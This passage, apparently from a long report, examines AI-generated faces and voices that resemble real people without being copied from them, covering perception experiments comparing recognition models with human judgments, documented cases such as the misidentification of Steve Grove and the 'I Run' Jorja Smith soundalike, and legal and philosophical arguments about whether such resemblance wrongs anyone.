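Hair length, face proportions and forehead height accounted for 47% of the influence on viewers judging faces from their own racial group, but only 25% for viewers judging faces from the other group, who paid more attention to skin. Juries or survey panels with different racial makeups might therefore judge the same likeness differently. The evidence for this is fairly limited, since the analysis covers only White and Asian viewers and the whole-face experiment had 35 from each group. The fitted models also explained only about half of the variation in people's choices.

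These shares are averages over many faces, so they don't show what matters for one unusual person. Eye spacing accounted for 2% of the influence on own-group viewers, but it could be the first thing people notice about Nora Voss. The shares also depend partly on how visibly the software changed each attribute.

Huang and colleagues trained their own similarity measure, also called AlignFace, on the choices and tested it on others they had held back. It picked the same version as most people 87% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The standard recognition models did significantly worse, at about 75% for ArcFace, 72% for CosFace and 70% for FaceNet.

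The reported gaps are consistent with a test of only 76 sets of pictures, on which ArcFace would have got 57 right, CosFace 55 and FaceNet 53. Differences that small could easily be due to chance, so the order of the three recognition models means little. The evidence that they did worse than AlignFace is stronger, but AlignFace had an advantage because it was trained on answers to the same question. Three other models without this training, two general-purpose and one trained on captioned pictures of faces, scored around 80%, which wasn't significantly lower than AlignFace's score.

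The researchers also left out the sets on which viewers were split between 30–70% and 70–30%. This is a common way to clean data, but it removes the cases most similar to a public dispute over a likeness. All the percentages would probably be lower with those sets included.

### Pairs of different faces

Recognition training did better in a second experiment. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, had 864 people compare pairs of different generated faces. Participants saw six pairs at a time and dragged them up or down the screen, with the least similar pair at the top and "same person" at the bottom. Each person sorted 12 of these sets, then sorted them all again.

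Guo and colleagues compared the results with the predictions of six neural networks. The networks shared one design but had learned different things. One had learned to identify 8,631 real people from photographs, and another to recognise everyday objects. Others had learned to compress and rebuild pictures of faces, or to work out the shape, pose and lighting behind a computer-rendered face. For each set of six pairs, the researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which without ties comes to

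$$\rho = 1-\frac{\sum d^2}{35}$$

where *d* is the difference between a pair's place in the network's order and its place in the participant's. If the network swaps two neighbouring pairs and gets everything else right, the result is 0.94. If it reverses the whole order, the result is −1.

Randomly chosen faces are a weak test of such networks. Two random strangers often differ in colouring, face shape, age and sex at once, so even networks that work in very different ways rank the pairs in a similar order. To tell the six networks apart, Guo and colleagues also had an optimiser adjust the faces until the networks disagreed as much as possible.

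All six networks fell short of the noise ceiling in every condition. The table lists the shortfall of the network trained to identify real people and the smallest shortfall of any network. Shortfalls are on a transformed correlation scale, which stretches differences near 1. If the ceiling were a correlation of 0.76, a shortfall of 0.42 would put the network's correlation at 0.52.

| Type of face | How researchers chose the pairs | Shortfall of the network trained to identify real people | Smallest shortfall of any network |
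|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered, seen from the front | At random | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Rendered, seen from the front | To make networks disagree | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Rendered, seen from two angles | At random | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Rendered, seen from two angles | To make networks disagree | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Photorealistic | At random | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Photorealistic | To make networks disagree | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The network trained to identify real people matched viewers' impressions better than the other five on random photorealistic faces, but it came last on random rendered faces turned 45° from each other. Across all conditions, it tied for first with the object-recognition network and the one that works out shape, pose and lighting. So how well a score matches people's impressions depends heavily on the pictures. Someone comparing Tilly Norwood with Briony Monroe would do best to use photographs taken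 from the same angle.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Most of the conflict probably comes from what participants had to compare. In the AlignFace experiment, both choices were edited versions of the same photograph. A recognition model learns to give pictures of one person similar embeddings despite changes in hair, make-up or lighting, so it learns to ignore some of the differences that viewers were judging. Most of the hair may also be missing from its input, because recognition systems usually crop pictures tightly around the face. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the two faces in a pair belonged to different people, and recognition training teaches a model to tell different people apart.

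The models differed too. CosFace and ArcFace were trained to force a margin between identities, as were the voice models that agreed less with listeners about which strangers sound alike. Guo and colleagues trained their network without a margin and took its predictions from whichever internal layer best matched the other participants. Running the same models on both tasks would show how much each of these differences matters.

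The question people are asked may also matter. *FED-Bench* (2026) compared several measures with people's judgments of whether an edit to someone's expression had preserved their identity. ArcFace agreed with people best among the face-only measures, although the pictures were edits, as in AlignFace. But those measures' agreement with people was only 0.54 to 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5.

A dispute over a lookalike is closer to the experiment by Guo and colleagues, because the generated face and the real one are different faces. This gives some reason to trust a recognition score in such a dispute more than the AlignFace results suggest. But the participants compared two unfamiliar faces side by side, whereas the people who wrote to Monroe saw one face and thought of her.

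### Real doubles

Since 1999, the Canadian photographer François Brunelle has been looking for unrelated people who look alike. In 2022, Joshi and colleagues published a study in *Cell Reports* that used 32 of his pairs to test whether lookalikes also have similar DNA. The team first ran the pictures through three facial recognition systems because, as one of the researchers says in Technology Networks' *Unrelated People Sharing Similar Faces Also Have Similar DNA*, calling the pairs lookalikes was a subjective judgment.

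All three systems matched 16 of the 32 pairs. Scimex's *People who look alike are likely to have similar DNA* describes the matched pairs as "clustered together", which may be a looser standard than passing a recognition threshold. Saliva samples showed that the doubles had similar genes but differed in their microbes and DNA methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Biometric Update's *some people really do have doppelgangers* reports that nine of the 16 pairs counted as "ultra" look-alikes.

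For half of the pairs that Brunelle had picked as doubles, at least one system didn't find a match. This is good evidence that people can see a strong likeness where software doesn't. It can't show how often that happens, because Brunelle had spent decades searching for striking pairs, and a portrait photographer's choice of pose and lighting can make two people look more alike. The study also didn't start from pairs that the software rated as similar, so it couldn't test whether software matches faces that people see as different.

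Towler and colleagues gave 177 people and ten face recognition networks the same 20 pairs of photographs, taken from a proficiency test for forensic examiners. When both photographs showed the same person, the pairs that people found more alike also tended to get higher similarity scores from the networks (average correlation 0.27). When the photographs showed different people, the pairs that people found more alike tended to get lower scores (average correlation −0.19).

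But only seven pairs showed different people, so the correlation of −0.19 could easily be due to chance. The test's designers had also chosen difficult pairs, which leaves less variation for people and networks to agree about. The people did agree with one another, though. Experts, who were either forensic examiners or people with a natural gift for recognising faces, had an average correlation of 0.37 on the same seven pairs. Combining the experts' answers with a network's also gave more accurate results than combining the answers of several people, which suggests that people and networks make different mistakes.

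Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, ran four commercial face recognition systems on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people and picked out pairs of strangers that each system had wrongly matched. Some pairs had passed a threshold set for one false match in 1,000, and others had passed thresholds as strict as one in 100,000. The researchers showed these pairs, mixed with a few pairs of photographs of the same person, to 801 untrained volunteers.

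Volunteers wrongly answered "same person" for between 8.5% and 21% of the pairs of strangers. Even when a commercial system scored two strangers as almost indistinguishable, about four in five viewers or more did not take them for the same person. Viewers made this mistake more often at stricter thresholds, so a higher score did go with a stronger likeness to human eyes. Their error rate also depended on the system, so people may catch one system's mistakes more easily than those of another, equally accurate system. However, each system contributed only three pairs of strangers at each threshold, so one unusually deceptive pair could account for much of a difference between systems.

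## The harms reported and the evidence for them

Volunteers in the passport photograph experiment harmed nobody when they mistook two strangers for one person, but outside the laboratory people act on such mistakes. They threaten the wrong man, or stream a song because they think a favourite singer is on it. A resemblance that people notice is enough to cause these harms. Sexual deepfakes also cause well-documented harm, but most of the evidence concerns replicas, and it is much less clear how often lookalikes do the same damage.

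### Innocent people identified from invented faces

On 7 January 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the masked agent. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, reports that users of the social network X then uploaded pictures and asked its chatbot, Grok, to remove the mask, and Grok filled in part of his face. Duke (2026), in *Fact Check*, found that nobody had recorded the agent without the mask before or after the shooting, so the footage did not show what was underneath. Hany Farid, who analyses digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, explains in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) that AI enhancement tends to make up facial details, so a sharp image can still be useless for identifying anyone.

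By that night the picture was circulating with the name Steve Grove. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reproduces a Facebook post with an AI-generated picture, a phone number and a call for people to demand Grove's prosecution. News organisations soon identified the agent as Jonathan Ross.

Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, woke up the next day to accusations all over his Facebook pages. He told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota, though Tuquero notes that he resembles the man in the AI pictures. Hillis (2026) reports in *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals* that Grove and his family received threats. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. Another Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, received thousands of hostile posts, and people called for a boycott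 of his newspaper.

The users who asked for the picture wanted a replica of the agent, but the face they got belonged to nobody and happened to resemble Grove, a shopkeeper in another state. Fact-checkers traced the pictures to stills of the agent, not to photographs of Grove, which makes this a much clearer case of a lookalike than Sky or the NotebookLM host.

The link between the resemblance and the name is less certain, and NPR couldn't establish where the name came from. According to Hillis, the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta told the publisher that people had probably put the invented face into a reverse image search, which wrongly returned "Steve Grove". If so, the face's likeness to one Grove set off the attacks on both.

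The base rates make this explanation plausible. At a false match rate of one in a million, an invented face would match about 340 people in the United States. If viewers are fooled as often as volunteers who were shown commercial systems' false matches, roughly 30 to 70 of those people would also look like the same person to them. A face search covering a large share of the web's photographs would probably find one of them. There were also several versions of the unmasked face, and each would have had its own matches.

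But the name may have come first. If somebody guessed it or made it up, people would have looked for men called Steve Grove and picked the one who best fitted the picture. The gun shop owner had served 23 years in the Army National Guard, so he may have seemed a likely federal agent whatever his face looked like. By his own account, he has "20 inches of hair". Someone could have tested DiResta's explanation by running the picture through the main search tools on the first evening. Searches are less informative now because news coverage has put the picture and the name on the same web pages.

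The publisher's experience shows that a name alone can cause much of the harm. Tuquero mentions a resemblance only for the gun shop owner, yet the campaign against the publisher was at least as large.

Internet users still make such pictures. After a shooting at an Idaho burger restaurant in August 2026, an "enhanced" picture of the gunman got more than 1.4 million views on X, and the *New York Post* published it. Tuquero (2026), in *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation*, reports that the features didn't match a photograph of the man from his college. Police had named the gunman, which made a false accusation less likely. But Tuquero describes such alterations as common after high-profile incidents and says some have led to false identifications.

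### False beliefs about who made or endorsed something

Many fans thought Jorja Smith was the singer on the dance track "I Run", the best-documented case of a generated voice misleading a large audience. The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025) reports that the track had millions of plays on TikTok before its official release. Smith posted a video denying that she was the singer, commenting "it's not meeeee". Around 14 November 2025, TikTok and the streaming services removed the track after recording industry bodies complained about copyright and impersonation.

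The two producers behind Haven, Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue, did little to correct the mistake. A spokesperson told Billboard that they were "just embracing that it does sound like her". Smith's label, FAMM, says the producers asked her to sing on a remix once the track had taken off. Stereogum's *Jorja Smith’s Label Seeking Royalties For Viral AI Song* quotes the label's complaint that they never mentioned AI when they asked. According to Music Business Worldwide, FAMM also alleges that Haven used four distributors to get around the usual takedown procedures.

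There is little doubt that listeners mistook the voice for Smith's. She had to deny publicly that she was the singer, and Haven's own spokesperson agreed that the voice resembled hers. Nobody has published an estimate of how many listeners were mistaken, though, and Haven's #JorjaSmith tag also suggested that the singer was Smith. Tang and Groh found that listeners fairly often take two strangers with similar voices for one person, so a suggestive tag could turn an ordinary resemblance into a widespread belief. Playing the original vocal, without the tag, to Smith's fans alongside several similar singers would show how much the voice alone contributed to the mistake.

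"I Run" may not be a lookalike case. FAMM believes the song's makers used an AI trained on Smith's catalogue, and the makers' account of their prompts doesn't rule that out. The 2023 track "Heart on My Sleeve", which seemed to feature Drake and The Weeknd, is a clearer case of imitation, and it also got millions of streams before platforms removed it. Both songs can deceive listeners in the same way, because listeners respond to the sound and don't know how it was made.

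People can know that a voice is artificial and still draw a false conclusion about the person it resembles. One former colleague of David Greene suspected, and another assumed, that he had a deal with Google. They did not think Greene was reading the document summaries aloud himself, but they thought he had endorsed the product. Someone who thought Sky sounded like Johansson could have made the same mistake, although she had declined to take part.

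A strong resemblance doesn't always mislead. Bariach and colleagues describe a commercial for Espresso Club, an Israeli competitor of Nespresso, with an actor who resembled Nespresso's presenter, George Clooney. Israel's Supreme Court held that a reasonable viewer would see no likeness, because the advertiser wanted to ridicule Nespresso, not imitate its presenter. Viewers presumably had to think of Clooney to get the joke, but didn't have to believe he was in the commercial.

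### Lost work

A performer loses a job to a soundalike if the client would otherwise have hired that performer. A soundalike can also weaken a performer's position in a negotiation, so that they are hired but paid less. Suppose an advertiser values a famous actress's voice at $1 million and an ordinary voice at $100,000, and an ordinary voice costs $50,000. The advertiser gains $50,000 by using the ordinary voice, so it will pay the actress up to $950,000. Now suppose a soundalike worth $800,000 to the advertiser is also available for $50,000. The advertiser would gain $750,000 by using it, so the most it will pay the actress falls to $250,000.

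The same reasoning applies to human impersonators, but a generated soundalike is cheaper to make and is available for any job. Scarlett Johansson had refused the work, so OpenAI's Sky voice can't have taken that commission from her. If it did harm her earnings, it did so by making her refusal or licence worth less the next time.

"I Run" is an unusually clear case of a generated voice being used in place of a singer. When the original disappeared from the platforms, Haven re-recorded it with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, and Music Business Worldwide reports that the new version entered the UK Top 40. Haven could evidently have worked with a singer from the start. But the singer who missed out the first time was whoever Haven would have approached, and there is no reason to think that was Smith. The only work Smith is known to have been offered because of the resemblance was the remix, and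 her label ignored the request.

In the first version, therefore, a synthetic voice replaced a singer, and it would have done so even if it had resembled nobody. Similarly, an actress might otherwise have played Tilly Norwood's film role, but it is hard to argue that Briony Monroe in particular would have.

Surveys of performers can't easily separate work lost to a soundalike from work lost to synthetic voices in general. A voice actor may know that bookings have fallen since synthetic voices became common, but clients rarely explain whom or what they chose instead. Better evidence would come from comparing performers who have a close soundalike in a commercial voice library with similar performers who don't, before and after the library's release. If only the first group lost bookings, or if it lost many more, resemblance would be the likely cause of the difference.

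The label FAMM also wants a share of the royalties. It says that if it received an award because AI wrote the melody and lyrics, it would divide the money among Smith's songwriters. That complaint is about training on songs, and it would stand even if the vocal sounded nothing like Smith. Spotify says it paid no royalties on streams of the original, so little of the disputed money can have come from those streams.

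### Sexual images that viewers attribute to a real person

There is strong evidence that sexual replicas do serious harm. Bariach and colleagues cite a 2019 report estimating that 96% of deepfake videos online were nonconsensual pornography, and another finding that 90% of such videos targeted women. Survivors have described the experience as sexual abuse. Some private individuals whose likeness appeared in sexual material had trouble keeping or finding a job.

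Nearly all of this evidence concerns material deliberately made from pictures of a real person. The harm should carry over to a lookalike if viewers mistake it for a woman they know, because her employer and neighbours won't ask how it was made. Someone could also try to create a lookalike on purpose by describing a celebrity without naming them, then insist that the picture shows no real person.

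Accidental lookalikes are harder to assess, but a rough calculation is possible. A typical viewer knows about 5,000 faces, so if a recognition system would match an invented face to one person in 100,000, about one viewer in 20 knows someone who matches. Volunteers took at most about a fifth of such matches for the same person, so about one viewer in 100 might see an acquaintance in the picture. A sexual picture with 10,000 viewers would then remind about 100 of them of someone they know. The true number is probably lower, because the volunteers were looking at strangers, whose faces are harder to tell apart than familiar ones.

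Most of those 100 viewers would think of different people, and few would mention it. This accidental harm would be spread thinly over private individuals who might never hear about the picture, so it could be fairly common without any case becoming public. It would also fall mostly on women. Bariach and colleagues cite research in which an early version of Stable Diffusion was 42% likely to sexualise women and 9% likely to sexualise men.

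The case in their review closest to a sexual lookalike involves no AI. In *Brophy v. Almanzar*, a man complained that the cover of an album by the rapper Cardi B showed his back tattoos on another model in a lewd pose. The model's face was hidden, so anyone who thought of the plaintiff did so because of the tattoos. But the tattoo design was allegedly his, which would make the picture partly a copy.

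### Distress

Johansson, Greene and Monroe all described being shaken by the resemblance. The singer Victoria Monét had a similar reaction to an AI artist called Xania Monét. According to Music Business Worldwide, she told Vanity Fair that the likeness felt "uncanny" and that she found it hard to believe nobody had used her name in a prompt. She acknowledged that she couldn't be certain the AI had learned from her music.

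That uncertainty is part of what distinguishes a lookalike from a clone. Someone who finds a clone of their voice at least knows what happened, but Monét and Monroe had to wonder whether somebody had used their work, whether they were imagining the likeness, and whether complaining would make them look vain.

People can judge their own distress better than outsiders can, so these accounts are credible evidence of distress. But they come from a handful of performers who chose to speak publicly, so they don't show how many people noticed a resemblance and were not bothered. People can also be too quick to treat a public complaint as evidence of harm. OECD's *NPR Host Sues Google Over Alleged AI Voice Likeness Theft*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies Greene's case as harm that has already happened. Its only support is the lawsuit, whose central claim Google denies.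 Greene's distress may be real even if Google never used his recordings, but the entry also treats the replication of his voice as established.

Laboratory studies of people hearing synthetic versions of their own voices haven't measured the distress that a lookalike causes. Participants in the VoiceMorph experiment rated how much each clip sounded like them, not how they felt about it. The cancer patients in Bengaluru did answer questions about their feelings, but they had agreed to the cloning and stood to benefit from it. To measure this distress, researchers would need to play people a voice that resembles theirs but wasn't cloned from it, and tell some of them that a company was using the voice for a purpose they dislike.

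### What remains of the harms taxonomy without a copy

Bariach and colleagues sorted the harms of AI-generated likeness into seven categories, drawing mainly on research about deepfakes. They define a likeness by what viewers could believe, not by how the picture was made, so the definition covers a convincing lookalike. The table shows how each category changes when nobody copied the person.

| Category | What it covers | Without a copy |
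|---|---|---|
| Reputational | Damage to someone's public standing, with possible financial or political effects | Remains if people take the face for that person |
| Sexual | Sexual depictions without consent | Remains if viewers attribute the picture to a real person |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | Sexual images of children | Remains even if the picture resembles no particular child |
| Security | Blackmail, extortion and fraud | Mostly needs a chosen victim, so a replica works better |
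| Representational | Pictures that misrepresent a person's culture or features | Mostly disappears, because the picture isn't meant to show that person |
| Misinformation and truth degradation | False beliefs about events, and growing doubt about real pictures | Remains |
| Illocutionary | Forcing someone to speak up and deny something | Remains in full |

The last category, illocutionary harm, fits lookalikes best. It occurs when a false depiction forces a person to make a statement they would otherwise never have made. Smith had to tell her fans that she wasn't the singer, and Steven Grove had to tell reporters that he wasn't a federal agent. The *Star Tribune* had to announce that the agent had no known affiliation with the newspaper. This harm doesn't depend on where the voice or face came from. Denial may even be harder for the target of a lookalike, who can't point to an original photograph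 and show how somebody altered it.

Bariach and colleagues also count it as a harm when people stop posting pictures of themselves for fear of misuse. This protects them better against replicas than against lookalikes. Grok could have produced the same face even if Grove had never put a photograph online. But a search engine would then have had no picture of him to return, so if DiResta is right, staying offline might have spared him.

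Bariach and colleagues argue that most harms arise when someone distributes a picture, not when someone generates it, because the person who generates it knows it is artificial. The Minneapolis case casts doubt on this. The X users who asked Grok to remove the agent's mask knew they were using AI, but many people apparently still believed that the result showed the agent's real face. Bariach and colleagues recommend watermarks for misleading pictures, but a watermark would only have told those users that the picture was artificial, not that the software was guessing what the agent looked like.

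The paper's other remedies work only if the generator has learned a particular person's likeness. Bariach and colleagues ask whether a model has "indexical sufficiency", meaning enough information about a person to produce their likeness other than by chance. A developer can block that person's name or remove their photographs from the training data, but neither step prevents a chance lookalike.

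### Ranking the harms by their evidence

The evidence is strongest for the misidentification of innocent people. Several news organisations and fact-checkers documented the Minneapolis pictures within days. One of the people targeted resembled the invented face, and the misidentifications led to threats and a lost account. The evidence linking the resemblance to the name is weaker, because it rests on DiResta's explanation, which is second-hand and unconfirmed.

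The next harm is false belief about who made or endorsed something. "I Run" shows confusion on a large scale, and its makers admitted that they played along with the resemblance. But Haven's tag contributed to the confusion, and it is still unsettled whether the voice was a lookalike or drew on Smith's recordings.

Distress ranks third among the harms. Four performers have described it in their own words, in cases where the makers deny copying or nobody has shown that copying took place. There is no good evidence of how common or lasting the distress is.

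The evidence that lookalikes take work from the people they resemble is weaker. Synthetic voices and faces can clearly take work from human performers, and in "I Run" a synthetic voice did a job that a singer later did. But none of the cases shows a client choosing a lookalike over the person it resembled, and neither Haven's track nor Norwood's film separates the effect of resemblance from the effect of cheap synthetic performers in general.

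Sexual images may do the most damage to each victim. The deepfake research that Bariach and colleagues review does not separate lookalikes from replicas, so its figures can't show how often viewers think a sexual image depicts a real woman when nobody used her photographs to make it. Bariach and colleagues call for research on whether harms from generated likenesses actually appear online.

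## Whether resemblance without copying wrongs anyone

Strangers threatened Steven Grove after a chatbot invented a face that looked like him, so the resemblance probably harmed him. But people can harm someone without wronging them, as when a café owner takes customers from the café next door. They can also wrong someone without doing harm. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) gives the example of a trespasser who damages nothing. The evidence of harm therefore doesn't settle whether the person a lookalike resembles has a complaint against its maker, if the maker copied nothing.

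### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic could argue that they have none:

1. You have a complaint against someone only if they took something from you.
2. Someone who makes a lookalike takes nothing from the person it resembles.
3. So that person has no complaint.

The argument succeeds only if both premises are true in the same sense of "took". If the word covers only things like photographs and recordings, the first premise is false, because someone who spreads a lie about you wrongs you without taking anything of that kind. If it also covers your reputation or your say over how others present you, the second premise is doubtful.

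The sceptic can retreat to a narrower claim that is much harder to refute. On this view, passing a double off as the real person is wrong because it is a lie, and the resemblance adds nothing to the wrong.

Kirkpatrick gives a counterexample to the idea that every complaint is about something taken. A owes B £50 and means to pay. B steals A's chequebook, forges a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. B has only the money A owed, but has still wronged A by authorising a payment that only A had the standing to authorise. The theft of the chequebook complicates the example, but the forgery would be wrong even if B had printed a blank cheque instead of stealing one.

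But the example also supports the narrower sceptic's view. If B happens to have the same name as A and similar handwriting, B can sign B's own cheques without forging anything. The signature becomes a forgery when B uses it as A's. By analogy, using a voice like Jorja Smith's wrongs nobody until somebody presents it as hers.

### What audiences come to believe

On the audience-belief view, a maker wrongs you by leading other people to believe something false about you, such as that you sang a song or endorsed a product. How the maker produced the voice doesn't matter. De Ruiter (2021) discusses a related idea, persona plagiarism, in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*. A persona plagiarist credits their own work to somebody else, the reverse of ordinary plagiarism. "I Run" fits this description whether or not the music generator had learned from Smith's recordings.

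The view needs a condition about responsibility. Listeners sometimes take two strangers for the same speaker without any prompting, and a singer can't be at fault for every such mistake. The makers of "I Run" are easier to blame because they encouraged the confusion.

A clear label is a problem for this view. De Ruiter points out that a deepfake with an explicit warning need not deceive anyone. Suppose a company chose a soundalike because Scarlett Johansson had refused the job, and had the voice begin every conversation with "This is not Scarlett Johansson". Nobody would be deceived, but many people would think she still had a complaint.

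Another difficulty is that some apparent wrongs have no audience. Kirkpatrick discusses the philosopher Carl Öhman's case of someone who makes a pornographic deepfake that nobody else can ever see or learn about. Öhman thinks most people would call this wrong. He asks how it differs from a private sexual fantasy, which most people accept, and calls this puzzle the pervert's dilemma. He answers that deepfake pornography belongs to a wider system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick replies that a rich, powerful man would also have a complaint if someone did this to him, so gender oppression can't be the whole explanation.

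Kirkpatrick admits that some people won't share the intuition about private deepfakes and that the disagreement ends in a stalemate. Even when deepfakes circulate, false belief may not be the main issue. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, describes a growing body of research that treats making and circulating the pictures without consent as the central harm of deepfake pornography.

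### Control over how one appears

These cases suggest that people also have a claim to control how others represent them. In *Reframing Deepfakes*, the legal scholar Rothman (2026) argues that losing control over one's name, likeness or voice damages self-determination, even when the public knows that a recording is fake. *The Right of Publicity* (Rothman, 2018) traces the legal right of publicity to the late nineteenth century, when it began as a privacy right against "wrongful publicity" for ordinary citizens as well as celebrities. It became a transferable property right only after changes in the 1950s, and Rothman wants it to return to its origins.

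De Ruiter defends a similar right on philosophical grounds. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends, so using someone's image against their will is already suspect. To explain why faces and voices matter, de Ruiter adds Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that people are their bodies rather than merely having them. Other people know us by our faces and voices, so someone who makes them appear to do things we never did interferes with who we are to others. A woman whose face appeared in a deepfake sex video told a journalist that victims desperately want to say "That's not me!", which is almost exactly what Smith told her fans about "I Run".

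It is less clear that de Ruiter's right covers lookalikes. The right forbids people to manipulate digital data that represent your face or voice in realistic footage you would object to. It covers a lookalike if data represent you whenever people recognise you in them, but not if the data must come from recordings of you. De Ruiter seems to mean data from recordings, and sets aside deepfakes that show people who don't exist. But the argument about how others know us applies just as well to a lookalike that people take for you.

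Kirkpatrick's theory has the same gap. It gives people a right against "algorithmic conscription", the use of their biometric features as raw material for synthetic media, and Kirkpatrick says this is not a general right to prevent resemblance. But Kirkpatrick justifies the right by people's interest in being the only source of the performances that others attribute to them. Smith's fans attributed a performance to her that she never gave, so that interest is at stake even if nobody used her recordings.

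Kirkpatrick has good reason to keep the right narrow. A broader one might forbid people to show a hairdresser a stranger's photograph or to paint a celebrity as a hobby. Kirkpatrick allows both, because the painter interprets the subject through their own skill, while a deepfake program processes the subject's data. On this theory, the sceptic is wrong that every complaint needs a harm or a loss, but may be right that lookalikes made without copying wrong no one.

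Rothman defines a deepfake broadly, as anything that depicts a person and falsely appears to be an authentic recording of them, whatever technology produced it. A soundalike presented as Smith would seem to qualify. A chance double is harder to classify, since a picture may not "depict" somebody its maker has never heard of.

Work on AI versions of particular people has a similar limit. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, by Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, defines these duplicates as models "designed to emulate real people". Requiring consent makes sense for them because the maker knows whom to ask, but the maker of a chance lookalike doesn't.

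### Whether a lookalike takes anything

One reply to the sceptic is that the generator learned from real people's photographs and recordings, so its output takes something from them. Rothman notes that it is unsettled whether training on people's identities violates their publicity rights. If training does wrong them, it does so whether or not the output resembles them. The dentist in Leeds, whose podcast was in the training data, would have a complaint even though no listener has noticed a resemblance. Ruth Calder, the invented radio presenter, would have no complaint of this kind about her soundalike.

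Blends make the mismatch worse. An equal mix of Nora Voss's face and another actress's can look to viewers like Voss alone. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) see a form of objectification in pornography that fuses parts of different women into a character who can't consent to anything. On that view, the other actress could have a serious complaint even though nobody can recognise her.

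Deliberate targeting is a better reply to the sceptic because it depends on the resemblance itself. A maker who sets out to evoke a star uses the public's familiarity with that star. The sceptic can answer that profiting from other people's efforts is often harmless, as when a restaurant opens beside a busy theatre. Lost income is not enough to show a wrong either. A cheap soundalike could reduce what an advertiser would pay a famous actress, but so could an equally popular actress who sounds nothing like her and works for less.

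The difference lies in whether the maker wants a low, husky voice because customers find it soothing or because it will remind them of Johansson. One way to tell is to ask whether the maker would still have paid extra for the voice if nobody had heard of her. If not, the maker is selling an association with her that she may have declined to sell. This is a real objection to the claim that a lookalike takes nothing, but proving the maker's motive would require casting notes or prompts that outsiders rarely see.

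### The actor who naturally sounds like a star

Suppose an actor narrates audiobooks in a natural voice that happens to resemble a star's. If the publisher credits the actor, listeners need not be misled, and the publisher has taken nothing from the star. The star may still dislike the resemblance, but the actor has an equal claim to control their own voice. A right that let the star silence the actor would deny the actor the control it is meant to protect.

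Such a right could also affect many people. Suppose about one professional actress in fifty sounds as much like Johansson as Sky does, and Johansson could veto voices that close to hers. If fifty stars each had a veto covering a similar share of the profession, an actress would need, on average, one star's permission to work in her own voice.

Using a licensed clone of the actor's voice makes little difference, because the actor has agreed to it. It matters more whether the publisher hired the actor so that customers would think of the star. If so, the star has some complaint against the publisher, but none against the actor for speaking naturally. The actor may still suffer if publishers become afraid to hire anyone who sounds like someone famous, so a credit or disclaimer is a fairer remedy than a ban.

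### The random face that matches a stranger

Suppose an invented face on a bank's poster happens to match a woman in another country. The maker didn't target her, use her photographs or say anything about her, and hardly anyone would say that the maker wronged her. Treating the resemblance as a wrong would also be impractical. An invented face typically matches thousands of living people, so a duty to avoid all resemblance would rule out nearly all invented faces. Checking a face against everyone alive would require a database of everyone's faces, which would threaten privacy much more than the poster does.

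In a variation on Öhman's case, Kirkpatrick imagines an algorithm that picks a woman's photograph at random and makes a pornographic deepfake from it, so the user never learns whom it shows. Another generator, which has never processed her photographs, could produce the same picture by chance. In both cases the user doesn't know who she is, and no one else sees the picture. If only the first picture wrongs her, the wrong must lie in the use of her photograph. Anyone who thinks both wrong her has to explain how a user can wrong a woman they have no connection with. If neither does, Kirkpatrick's theory loses its main support.

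The picture of the Minneapolis agent differed from the bank's poster because people presented it as the real face of a man who had killed someone. They couldn't have known that it would resemble Grove, but they could have foreseen that it would resemble somebody. We can reasonably expect more care from someone who publishes an invented face as evidence than from someone who puts one on a poster.

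### The face that only suggests someone

A designer alters a star's face until nobody could mistake it for a photograph of the star, but it still reminds people of the star. The result might be a cartoon cat with the star's eyebrows. De Ruiter's right doesn't cover this image because it isn't realistic enough, and Rothman's definition doesn't cover it because it doesn't appear to be a recording. On the audience-belief view, the image is harmless unless people think the star endorsed it.

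Kirkpatrick's theory gives a stranger result. An animator is allowed to draw a crude caricature of a politician, but a designer who makes an equally crude one by feeding photographs to a generator may be processing the politician's data without permission. Two pictures that look the same would then differ morally because of the tool used to make them. That is defensible if the wrong lies in using the data, but such a wrong has little to do with how the politician appears to the public.

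The designer targeted the star by trying to make people think of them. Every political cartoonist does the same to their subjects, so targeting alone can't make something wrong. Rothman says that some unauthorised deepfakes should remain permitted, especially those that tell creative stories about historical events or comment on politics without deceiving anyone. The case for permitting a deepfake is weaker when it could replace the person's own work. Using the cat to mock the star is therefore easier to defend than using it to sell cat food, though a dissenting judge in *White v. Samsung* warned that protecting celebrities even from commercial uses that evoke them could stifle creativity.

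A designer who makes a likeness less accurate to avoid one objection may invite another. *AI Automatons* (2025) associates faithful simulations with legal claims over a person's likeness, and poor ones with misrepresentation and damage to reputation.

### The person with common features

A man with an ordinary face may often come across generated faces that look like his. If resemblance alone gave him a complaint, he would have one against a great many makers. Thousands of other people would have the same complaint about the same face, so a maker would need permission from all of them. Bariach and colleagues mention French legal theorists who opposed a right to one's likeness more than half a century ago because it is hard to prove that a picture represents a specific person, an objection that is very strong in this man's case.

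Nora Voss, with her unusual eyes and eyebrows, could show that a face evokes her much more easily than the ordinary man could. That seems unfair if the right protects dignity, since he has as much dignity as she does. Post and Rothman (2020), in *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity*, separate four interests behind publicity claims: a person's performances, the commercial value of their identity, their autonomy and their dignity. Everyone has an interest in autonomy and dignity, but only a few people have a famous performance or a valuable identity to protect.

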